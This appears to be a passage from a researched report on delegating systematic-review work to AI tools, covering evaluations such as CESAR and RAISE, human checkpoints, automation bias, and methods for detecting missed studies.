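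Results are less impressive for appraising studies. Cruz and colleagues cite a test on 30 trials in which language models got 84.5–89.5% of the individual bias judgements right. The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes that general-purpose models have not shown enough agreement with experts to appraise studies alone, and that the benefit of combining people and models shrinks sharply when the judgement depends on context. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a more modest design, in which software finds the relevant passages in a trial report and proposes answers for an expert to review. Its developers released 521 assessments from a real review of trials in children, tested four models on them and reported that current models still had clear limitations.

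### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

In its best-known result, the otto-SR team redid a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, in two days. On the project page, the team equates this with about 12 work-years of traditional labour and calls the performance "superhuman". The revised abstract contains neither that word nor the two-day figure.

The reviews involved 146,276 citations. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. If this is right, the significance of the main result changed in a quarter of the reviews, which reflects badly on the human process. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original searches, since otto-SR was also updating the reviews. But the project page reports a median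 of two studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed.

This finding also makes the screening test harder to interpret, because the test used the original authors' decisions as the correct answers. If published reviews often omit eligible studies, some of otto-SR's "false inclusions" may have been correct.

To get this result, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the team ran the meta-analyses on outputs that people had verified. So the experiment supports using a machine when people judge its disagreements with an existing review. A new review has no earlier decisions to compare against, so reviewers don't get a short list of doubtful cases.

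Critics have mostly objected to the lack of independent testing. A health librarian writing on UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page could not assess the tool in July 2025 without access to it, and the page still lists it as unreleased in 2026. Cochrane made a more general complaint when it launched its own evaluation of AI tools. According to Knowledgespeak, it said that many studies replicating its reviews at speed had methodological limitations and that developers had often run them. Gartlehner and Nussbaumer-Streit's group, responding partly to otto-SR, called fully autonomous evidence synthesis "a distant prospect". The group also expects a large number of automated reviews that look sound but lack critical evaluation. These objections don't show that otto-SR's figures are wrong, and a human process that misses studies also deserves scrutiny.

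### An independent test

Cochrane's own evaluation, CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods), tests how well tools perform when people other than their developers use them in live reviews, a question the otto-SR study left open. Reviewers need this information. In a 2022 survey described by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of respondents had used automation tools, but many had abandoned them, mainly because they didn't know how well a given tool performed.

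*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI tools with one shared control, in which two trained people independently do each step. It tests abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, with the AI tool either assisting people or working alone. The design comes from drug trials and lets researchers drop a weak tool or add a new one without restarting the study.

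*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner's slides for the National Academies, describes the study design. The team plans to use 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews and assign tools to them at random. It will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers change, record how long people spend, and grade errors by whether they could lead to a wrong conclusion. Cochrane received 48 submissions, shortlisted nine, and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. It evidently took otto-SR seriously too, since otto-SR made the shortlist and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, one point more than Laser AI.

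CESAR's stopping rules put numbers on "good enough". Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that CESAR stops using a tool for screening if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 92% and 97%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of its extractions contain a major error. The human screeners in the otto-SR study had a sensitivity of 81.7%, just above the 80% minimum. However, the sensitivity limits came largely from a survey of user expectations, which are a weak guide to how many missed studies would change a conclusion.

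CESAR has not yet published results that could settle the matter. Cochrane expected them in the latter part of 2026. The protocol appeared in August, and the project was due to end on 30 November, according to the University for Continuing Education Krems. Even good results will have limits because the sample is small and not random, the analysis is exploratory, and updating a review is easier than starting one, since the criteria already exist.

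The study also has a commercial tie. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions he works for, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he has no personal stake. Such ties are sensitive in this field. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge staff to describe their own tool, published the paper and then retracted it over conflicts of interest, although the authors had declared their equity in the company.

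### What reviewers must show before they use a tool

In late 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews and set standards for them, issued a joint position. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the whole review and must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

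Review authors should decide whether to use AI while they write the protocol, and consider who will use the review and how much error those people can tolerate. They also have to justify using that specific tool for their review. A published evaluation of the tool on a similar subject, preferably by someone without a stake in it, may be enough. Otherwise, they may need to run a pilot.

RAISE sets out a procedure for applying these principles. A reviewer first examines a tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, usability, transparency and licensing. Flemyng lists several reasons to stop there, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that rest only on the developer's studies, and no means of auditing the tool. At present, otto-SR would probably fail for the second reason.

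The 2026 version of RAISE then places each use in one of five categories. A reviewer may:

- use the output directly, while allowing for known limitations;
- use it after a person has verified it;
- use it after validating the tool within the review;
- use it only to explore ideas or to supplement established methods;
- not use it at all.

To verify an output, a person typically reads all of it and corrects it where necessary. To validate a tool, the team tests it on material from its own review and, if the tool performs well enough, can rely on outputs that nobody has read individually. Thomas and Hair assign question formulation, drafting and query translation to verification, and screening, extraction and quality assessment to validation. Flemyng says that every tool based on a large language model currently needs verification or validation.

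The guidance sets no standard for what is good enough, and Flemyng admits that the field has no consensus on this. Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, told The New Republic that the guidance covers what people should do but not how to do it (*How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*).

People within Cochrane also disagree about how much a team may delegate. Under RAISE, a team that has validated a tool could apparently let it screen alone. Gartlehner and Nussbaumer-Streit's group, which sets methods for Cochrane's rapid reviews, tells authors not to automate any step fully and wants a person to verify all AI outputs. Flemyng describes human oversight as mainly a conscious and justified decision to use AI, and holds that authors who meet the other three expectations (responsibility, rigour and reporting) have also met the expectation of oversight. A team could fit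 that description without checking any of the tool's individual decisions, which is weaker oversight than most people mean when they ask for a human in the loop.

### Full automation or a human reviewer

The case for full automation starts with the cost of current reviews. Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate of $141,000 in staff costs for one review, while the developers of the automated system LUMEN report a median cost of $22.65. Delay matters at least as much as money. The New Republic notes that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared. If software can update a review every week, a slightly less accurate review may serve patients better than a more accurate one that is two years old.

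It may be no less accurate, since people miss studies and copy numbers wrongly. The same workflow would probably do better today, because the models available in late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Requiring people to check everything would also remove much of the saving.

Human reviewers are worth keeping partly because a model's errors can be systematic, while a tired person's are scattered. A model that misreads one inclusion criterion can repeat the mistake across thousands of records, and it may remove every study of a certain type. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of 18 models in which the amount of work saved depended strongly on how the researchers had worded the criteria.

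An author should be accountable for her review, but that alone doesn't show that her checking improves it. Gartlehner and Nussbaumer-Streit's group concedes that human oversight is fallible. Whether people catch a machine's errors probably depends on how the check works, and has to be tested.

Having both a person and AI screen records looks better than delegating all of the screening or none of it. Both Cochrane statements suggest using AI as a second reviewer where a team has only one person. Suppose the person misses 13% of relevant studies, the AI misses 3.3%, and a record is kept if either of them selects it. If their errors were independent, together they would miss about 0.4% (0.13 × 0.033).

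The true figure would be higher, because some abstracts are hard for everyone. In the 2020 trial, pairs of people missed 3%, whereas two people who each miss 13% would jointly miss 1.7% if their errors were independent. Even if a person's and a machine's errors overlapped to the same degree, the combination should do much better than the person alone. It requires some extra reading, since it also keeps the false inclusions of both.

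The evidence for removing the last human from screening or extraction is promising but limited, and most of it comes from developers. CESAR should improve it. There is not yet a comparable case for removing the last human from setting the question, running the search of record or drawing the conclusions.

### What to delegate

A team can delegate a step fully if its errors are cheap or if a person will catch them later in the normal course of the work. It should delegate only partly if an error could change the conclusion but a person can check the output against a source, or against her own decision. It should keep any decision that determines what the review is about or what it concludes. For a systematic review in late 2026, this gives roughly the following division:

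| Step | Delegate | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the topic | Fully | Treats the results as background, not as the search |
| Question and inclusion criteria | Not at all | Decides, though AI may suggest options |
| Search strategy | Partly | Approves the terms and checks every line of each query |
| Abstract screening | Partly | Screens alongside the AI, and keeps a record if either would |
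| Full-text screening | Partly | Decides each case where she and the AI disagree |
| Data extraction | Partly | Checks every number in the main analysis against the paper |
| Appraisal for bias | Partly | Makes the judgement, using passages the AI has found |
| Synthesis and conclusions | Not at all | Chooses what to pool and writes the conclusions |

The last row follows RAISE, which advises against using AI to interpret results or summarise across studies, according to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Ordinary statistical software can still do the arithmetic.

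Screening is the step most likely to move from partly to fully delegated. A team could reasonably let a tool screen alone if independent researchers had tested it on a similar subject, if it missed no more studies than a pair of human screeners in a pilot on the team's own records, and if the review's users could tolerate an occasional missed study. This might suit a monthly update of an existing review, but probably not a first review that will determine whether doctors use a drug, at least until results from CESAR or something like it are available.

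The same reasoning leads to different choices outside medicine. A lawyer who needs one good precedent can delegate the whole search, as long as she reads the case and confirms that no court has overruled it. A patent attorney who wants to invalidate a patent can also let an agent look for the one document he needs, and then read it himself. But if the agent finds nothing, the attorney needs to know how thorough the search was before telling a client that no such document exists.

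## Setting checkpoints that experts use to check

If a team delegates only part of a step, someone has to examine what the system did before the work moves on. A checkpoint is a point where the system stops until a person has approved or changed its output. Checkpoints are easy to add to software, but it is much harder to ensure that the person who clicks "approve" has checked anything. Few studies have observed professionals checking an automated search, so the best evidence on how well people check comes from doctors reading AI advice about patients.

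### Where a person can step in

Stepping in takes the least effort before the search, when the expert approves the question, the inclusion criteria and the search plan and can fix a mistake in minutes. While the system runs, she can redirect it, for example by telling it to stop reading news articles and look for trials. After it screens the records, she can change which studies are included before it extracts anything from them. Finally, she can accept or reject the draft.

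Redirecting depends on the user's attention, because the system keeps running. If she goes to lunch, the run will finish without her. A true checkpoint pauses the run until she comes back.

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a research prototype from Tampere University in Finland that has three checkpoints. CoSLR drafts research questions and Boolean queries, which the researcher can edit, and retrieves nothing until she approves the search strategy. She then selects the relevant papers herself and uploads them. She must also validate the report before she can export it.

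*From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists saving users effort among the main advantages of deep research. Every checkpoint reduces that saving, so a checkpoint that catches nothing adds work without any benefit.

### A flawed plan and its correction

Suppose a geriatrician asks whether newer blood thinners cause less serious bleeding than warfarin in people aged 75 or over with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The newer drugs are called direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs). A system might propose the plan in the left-hand column below. The plan is invented, but it looks reasonable enough that many users would approve it.

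| Proposed step | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "DOAC", "warfarin" and "elderly" | Many papers use the older name "novel oral anticoagulant" or only the name of a drug | Add the older name, all four main drugs and the subject headings |
| Keep randomised trials from the past five years | The four large trials that compared these drugs with warfarin appeared between 2009 and 2013 | Remove the date limit |
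| Keep trials that enrolled only people aged 75 or over | The large trials enrolled younger adults too, and reported older patients as a subgroup | Include any trial with separate results for this age group |
| Compare the number of bleeds | This counts a nosebleed the same as a brain haemorrhage | Use a standard definition of major bleeding, and report bleeding in the brain and the gut separately |

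The date and age limits would do the most damage because they would remove all four large trials but could keep FRAIL-AF, a Dutch trial published in 2023. The trial enrolled frail patients already taking older drugs similar to warfarin, and those who switched to newer drugs bled more than those who did not. A report built on this plan could cite FRAIL-AF accurately and still mislead the geriatrician, because the trial tested whether such patients should switch, not which drug a new patient should start on.

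A cardiologist would probably object to the date limit, because she remembers the trials. She might not notice the missing search terms, which a librarian would look for first. So approving a plan may take two people, or one person with a good checklist. The check is also far easier at this point than in the finished report, where every source would be recent and about the right patients, and nothing would suggest that a date limit had removed the main evidence.

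### Systems that let users watch and intervene

*Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that experts can improve an automated review while it runs. It presents InsightAgent, which starts from records that a search has already found and shows each as a dot on a circular map, with the most relevant near the centre and similar articles close together. InsightAgent then divides the map into clusters, about nine on average, and assigns an agent to each. Each agent reads outward from the centre, decides which articles to include and keeps a running summary of their findings.

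The user can watch each agent's path across the map. She can redirect an agent by dragging it to an article it has missed, giving it an instruction in chat, such as to focus on randomised trials, or editing its research question and inclusion criteria. A diagram links each finding to the articles it draws on.

Nine medical experts who had experience of publishing systematic reviews used InsightAgent to redo 15 published ones. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of the same system running alone. These are the figures for the version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

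| | Running alone | With an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71.1% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 51.9% | 79.8% |
| Quality of the review (published review = 100) | 62.4 | 79.7 |

If 50 studies were relevant, the system would find about 36 alone and 49 with an expert. The system alone took a few minutes per review, while the experts needed about an hour and a half, which seems a good use of their time.

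The benefit may be smaller than the recall figures indicate. Qiu and colleagues reused the published search strategies, so the figures measure screening, not the search. The experts also knew the topics, and most of the reviews had appeared in 2024, so some experts may have remembered which studies the reviews included. The agents read only titles and abstracts. They could not pool results statistically or give stronger studies more weight, and steering did not fix this.

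Qiu and colleagues also asked participants to score reviews completed before and after a single intervention, with 50 pairs for each type of intervention. Editing the question or criteria clearly improved coverage, although participants did this least often. Dragging agents to missed articles helped moderately. Chat helped less consistently, partly because some participants used it only to ask questions. These results fit the anticoagulant example, where correcting one criterion would help more than adding papers one at a time.

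InterDeepResearch applies similar ideas to general web research. Its developers first watched eight frequent users of commercial products, one of whom said they had seen the agent go off course but could do nothing about it. InterDeepResearch lets the user stop the run at any time. It also draws a graph of which steps depended on which, and can trace a selected sentence back to the passages that support it.

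*InterDeepResearch* illustrates this with a recruiter who wants to find the Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. She sees that many web pages returned errors, compares the company names with the original list and finds that the agent made some of them up. She then stops the run and tells the agent to follow the list. A user who saw only the final report would have had little chance of finding the cause.

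In the user study, 15 frequent users of deep-research products rated the system 4.80 out of 5 for making the process clear and 4.40 for letting them steer it. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether steering made the answers more accurate. One participant said he trusted the final report because he had built up trust in the agent along the way, but users can watch an agent work without verifying what it found.

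*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested a third system, deep cognition, with 13 graduate students. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on a question of their own choice, then put the same question to products from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The students found deep cognition easier to interrupt and steer, and rated its reports 4.10 out of 5 on average with interaction and 2.52 without. Google's Gemini still scored higher for coverage (4.46 against 4.00) and relevance (4.62 against 3.77). In this study, interaction greatly improved deep cognition's reports but did not make them clearly better than Gemini's.

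Ye and colleagues also tested Deep cognition on 22 hard web-search questions with known answers. It answered 9 correctly by itself, 16 with graduate-level users, and 10 with users who had about a middle-school level of knowledge. If this holds up, intervening does little good unless the person has knowledge that the system lacks. The result is tentative because each group had only four people, but it supports having a qualified person at the checkpoint.

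The students actively helped clarify the question, supplied references they knew and redirected the search, but mostly left the system alone while it reasoned and summarised web pages. One said he would assume the AI could find the useful information by itself, but a system can drop a caveat or misread a result when it summarises.

### Why people approve without checking

CoSLR shows how a mandatory checkpoint might fail. Islam and colleagues asked 63 people to try a simplified review for about 15 minutes and then fill in a questionnaire. One question was how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 people chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. About a third therefore seemed willing to let unverified output stand, even though the system was designed around verification.

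The study is weaker than its title suggests. Most participants were students and researchers in software engineering, they didn't need experience with systematic reviews, and none of them completed one. More importantly, they reported their attitudes, and nobody observed whether they checked the output. Researchers may check output they say they trust because their name is on the paper, or approve output they say they distrust because they are busy. The study also had no version of CoSLR without checkpoints, so it can't show whether the checkpoints made people more careful.

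People who identified as researchers gave high trust ratings less often than other respondents (30% against 43.5%), but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real. People who reported more trust also tended to expect to save more time. Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI.

The CoSLR developers' criticism of their own design is more convincing than the survey. A user can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so the system records only that she reached the step, not whether she examined anything. Several participants asked for clearer checkpoints and better links from the text to its sources, which suggests some of them wanted to check the text but found it hard.

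This problem is generally called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. A cardiologist makes an error of commission if she accepts the five-year limit although she knows about the older trials. She makes an error of omission if she never wonders whether a drug name is missing from the query. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent in a search.

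Experts can be too suspicious of AI output. At a medical symposium in 2026, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but seeing its results did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its output too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. A reviewer who keeps overruling a good screening tool can similarly lose relevant studies.

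The aim is therefore trust calibration, which means checking output more closely the more likely it is to be wrong. An expert with well-calibrated trust would accept a routine exclusion quickly and spend her time on the date limit. This is difficult with a deep-research system because its reports are usually fluent even when the search behind them was poor.

### What professionals do when the AI is wrong

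There is a lot of research on doctors working with AI, but much less on whether they rely on it appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported favourable results. Only 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 asked people about it, 17 observed their behaviour and 6 measured calibration, for example by comparing people's reliance on the AI with a reference standard; some studies used more than one method. Strong and colleagues conclude that the literature can't show how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, and the CoSLR study has the same gap.

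The studies that did observe behaviour are worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

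| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and its errors were not necessarily those a real product would make. The exact figures therefore won't apply to a clinic, but the readers were professionals doing their own job with the image in front of them.

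Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

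Automation bias explains only part of those 14 points. The control group had correct advice on all six cases, so on three of them the other group both lost useful help and was misled by flawed advice. A group without AI would have separated the two effects. But the average also includes the three cases where both groups had correct advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably greater than 14 points.

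*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it. The review also cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. That is a problem for deep research, which is hard to verify. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again in a minute, but a clinician checking whether a search was thorough would have to redo much of it.

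Findings from real clinics may be less alarming than those from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The physicians evidently weren't just copying the chatbot, but they may have made little use of it, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

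### Ways to make people check

An obvious remedy is for the expert to form her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Strong and colleagues recommend designing systems to encourage this. The approach suits screening well, because two human reviewers already judge independently, and an expert who hasn't seen the AI's decision can't defer to it. For a search plan, she could spend five minutes writing down the main concepts, limits and outcomes she would use, then compare them with the AI's plan. The approach suits a long draft less well, since nobody will write their own report first, but she can still note what answer she expects and why.

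*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order in an experiment on judging teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored each video, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had also replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Given one wrong score and one sound one, the raters' answers would pick out the wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the raters were critical but far from reliable. Everyone judged first, so the study doesn't show how much the order itself helped.

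Software can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick acceptance and require some reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021. Their results, cited by Islam and colleagues, showed that these steps reduced over-reliance on AI but that users rated them as less useful than quicker interfaces. This makes them hard to sell, and it means that good usability ratings are weak evidence that people are checking.

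*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested these functions on the kind of plan that deep-research systems now show. An AI produced a plan and a draft for writing tasks done by 214 participants. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step changed, and others did both or neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both was not better and may have been worse. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which prompt works.

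These were general writing tasks, but the prompt is easy to try on a search plan. A careful reader who is asked what the anticoagulant plan assumes could answer that it assumes the important trials are recent and enrolled only older people, and then look up whether either is true. If she is asked "Does this plan look right?", she is more likely to just say yes.

Another approach is to tell people where to look. In a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial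 tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. A traffic light could also create a new automation bias, because people may stop checking anything marked green.

Asking the AI to explain its choices seems less dependable. Strong and colleagues found that explanations often helped, but some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. A deep-research system can produce a plausible justification for a bad date limit as easily as for a good one.

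A second reviewer helps most if she works independently, because seeing that a colleague has already approved the plan gives her another reason to accept it. AI can do some of this reviewing cheaply. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a team that pooled all the reviewers' comments might have to read many useless ones.

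All seven errors that every reviewer missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. A missing drug name or trial is also an omission, so a second AI reviewer is likely to be worst at catching the errors that matter most for recall. Teams should use one to review a plan or a draft, but they still need someone who knows what should be in it.

These remedies all take time, and an expert who has to justify every click will soon start typing nonsense into the box. Islam and colleagues propose making a checkpoint more demanding where an unnoticed error would do more harm. They suggest requiring users to open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the inclusion decisions and the final synthesis, with lighter confirmation elsewhere. The search plan deserves the same treatment. For a systematic review, the checkpoints might work like this:

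| Checkpoint | What the expert does before she can approve |
|---|---|
| Question, criteria and plan | Writes down her own concepts and limits, compares them with the plan, and lists what the plan assumes |
| Early in the run | Reads the first queries and some of the records the system rejected |
| Screened set | Makes her own decisions without seeing the AI's, then settles the disagreements |
| Draft | Opens the sources behind the claims on which the conclusion depends |

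Nobody appears to have tested this whole arrangement on real reviews. InsightAgent's results suggest that an expert can add a lot in an hour or two, but those experts were in a study and knew someone would examine their work.

### Measuring the checking with planted errors

A team can test its checkpoints by planting errors. Someone other than the reviewer changes a few items, such as an extracted number or an inclusion decision, and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewer then checks the material as usual, and the team counts how many planted errors she catches.

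Suppose a reviewer checks 200 extracted items to which a colleague has added 20 errors, and she catches 14 of them. Her detection rate is

$$d = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70$$

If the 200 items also contain 20 real errors, and she catches those at the same rate, the number that gets past her is

$$20 \times (1 - 0.70) = 6$$

So her check would reduce the share of wrong items from 10% to 3%, which is useful but not enough to call the items verified. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so from 2 to 11 of the real errors could remain. If she had caught 70 out of 100, the interval would be about 60% to 79%. Few projects have room for 100 planted errors, but a team could combine its results from several reviews.

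In practice, nobody knows in advance how many real errors there are, but the team can estimate the total by dividing the number of real errors she found by her detection rate. If she found 14, the estimate is 14/0.70, or 20, which again leaves about 6 missed. If that is too many for the decision at hand, a second person should check the items independently.

The team should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who marks every item as suspicious will catch all 20 planted errors and be no help. Planting good errors takes care. In the study of teaching videos, the researchers altered 34 scores and had to discard 8 as invalid tests. Someone also has to remove every planted error afterwards, since one left in a published review would be worse than no test.

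The most serious weakness is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers that a language model had drawn from a database. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted, and others stopped 70–90%, but the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. If the reviewer in the example caught real errors at that rate, she would miss about 11 of the 20, not 6. The size of the gap may differ for human reviewers, but a detection rate from planted errors is best treated as an upper estimate.

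It helps if planted errors copy mistakes the system has actually made, such as a swapped treatment group or a criterion applied too strictly. A team can also put a bad date limit into a plan and see whether anyone objects. But a reviewer can only catch what she can see or thinks to look for. If the search missed a trial she has never heard of, she will approve the screened set however carefully she reads it, so the team also has to test the search.

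## Checking whether the search missed relevant studies

A missed study is the hardest error to see in a finished report, because the report has no sentence about it to check.

An expert's sense that a reference list looks right is little help in spotting missing studies, because AI tools tend to find the studies that experts already know. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots and collected 720 answers (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). Together, the answers cited 328 of the 442 studies in the reviews. The 114 uncited studies were mostly smaller, with a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the cited ones. A cardiologist who scans such a list will probably see every large trial she remembers and conclude that the search went well.

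A study can go missing because the system has no access to it, because its queries don't retrieve it, or because it rejects the study at screening. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, give enough detail to separate these causes. They repeated four published reviews with the paid version of Elicit, which picked the 500 records it ranked as most relevant and then screened them. Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 studies that the original teams had included:

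| What happened to the study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the index that Elicit searches | 15 | 12% |
| In the index, but not among the 500 records | 76 | 61% |
| Among the 500, but rejected at screening | 34 | 27% |

Some tests can detect only one kind of loss. A team that checked only the records Elicit rejected at screening could have found at most 34 of the 125.

### Seed studies

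The easiest test uses seed studies, which the team already knows to be relevant. Someone lists them before the search, doesn't give the list to the system, and then checks whether they appear in the results. In the anticoagulant example, the four large trials would have been obvious seeds, and their absence would have revealed the five-year date limit.

Seed studies are very good at catching complete failures. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes PubMed searches that a language model wrote for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 87%, and 62 of the searches found every study, but three found none. The high average would not help a team that got one of those three, but checking for a single seed study would probably have revealed the problem.

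Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a search that misses many relevant studies can still find every seed. If a search has recall $R$, and the team's $k$ seeds are a random sample of the relevant studies, the chance that the search finds every seed is roughly $R^k$. A search with 80% recall would find all of five seeds about a third of the time, and all of ten about a tenth of the time. Finding all ten would be fairly good evidence, since it would rule out recall below about 74% with 95% confidence.

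Real seeds are rarely a random sample. People name the famous trials, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that these are the easiest to find. It helps to include some small, old or oddly titled studies, perhaps from the reference list of an earlier review, and to hold a few seeds back. Once a searcher has added a term to catch a missing seed, finding that seed no longer tests the search.

Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, suggest using AI search platforms to collect a larger set of key references for testing an ordinary database query. This is sensible when a librarian wrote the query, but it is a poor way to test another AI system, because both may overlook the same studies.

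### Citation chasing

The next test is citation chasing, which means looking through the reference lists of the studies the system found and through later papers that cite them. It doesn't depend on search terms, so it can turn up a study that describes its topic in words nobody thought to search for.

*BibliZap* evaluates an automated tool for finding missed studies on 66 published reviews. A PubMed search alone found 75% of the included references on average. Adding the tool's 500 highest-ranked suggestions raised this share to 91% and increased the median number of records to screen from 1,889 to 2,388. Adding all of its suggestions raised the share to 97%, a much smaller gain for the extra screening, as the median rose to 8,422 records.

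Citation chasing also roughly tests the original search. If a round of chasing from 40 studies adds no eligible ones, that is reassuring, but if it adds ten, the search was poor and there are probably more to find. Chasing works badly for studies that few people cite, such as new papers, unpublished trials and work from a research community that others ignore, so it can't show that none of these are missing.

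### An independent expert search

A more expensive test is to have a librarian search for studies on the same question without seeing the agent's results. Suppose the agent finds 40 relevant studies, the librarian finds 35, and 30 are on both lists. Together they have found 45 different studies (40 + 35 − 30).

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many studies exist. The librarian found 30 of the agent's 40, or 75%. If she found 75% of all relevant studies, her 35 imply a total of

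$$\hat{N} = \frac{35}{30/40} = \frac{40 \times 35}{30} \approx 47$$

About two studies would still be missing, and the agent alone would have found about 86% of the relevant studies (40 of about 47). Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The estimate assumes that a study missed by one searcher is no harder than average for the other to find. If both miss the same hard-to-find studies, 47 is too low, and the error can be large. In Liu and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's answers cited 303 of the studies Cochrane had included and Claude's cited 236, with 212 in common. Together they cited 327 studies, and the formula gives a total of about 337, which would mean that only ten were missing. In fact, 115 were missing. An agent and a librarian probably search less alike than two chatbots do, but a study with a vague title and no abstract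 is hard for either to find.

The estimate can also be too high if the two searches cover different sources, because they then overlap less than chance would predict. For a review of fertility treatments, Elicit found four eligible trials that the original searches had missed, none of which was in MEDLINE or Embase. The list of studies that only one search found is therefore more dependable than the estimated total, and it is useful whatever the total is.

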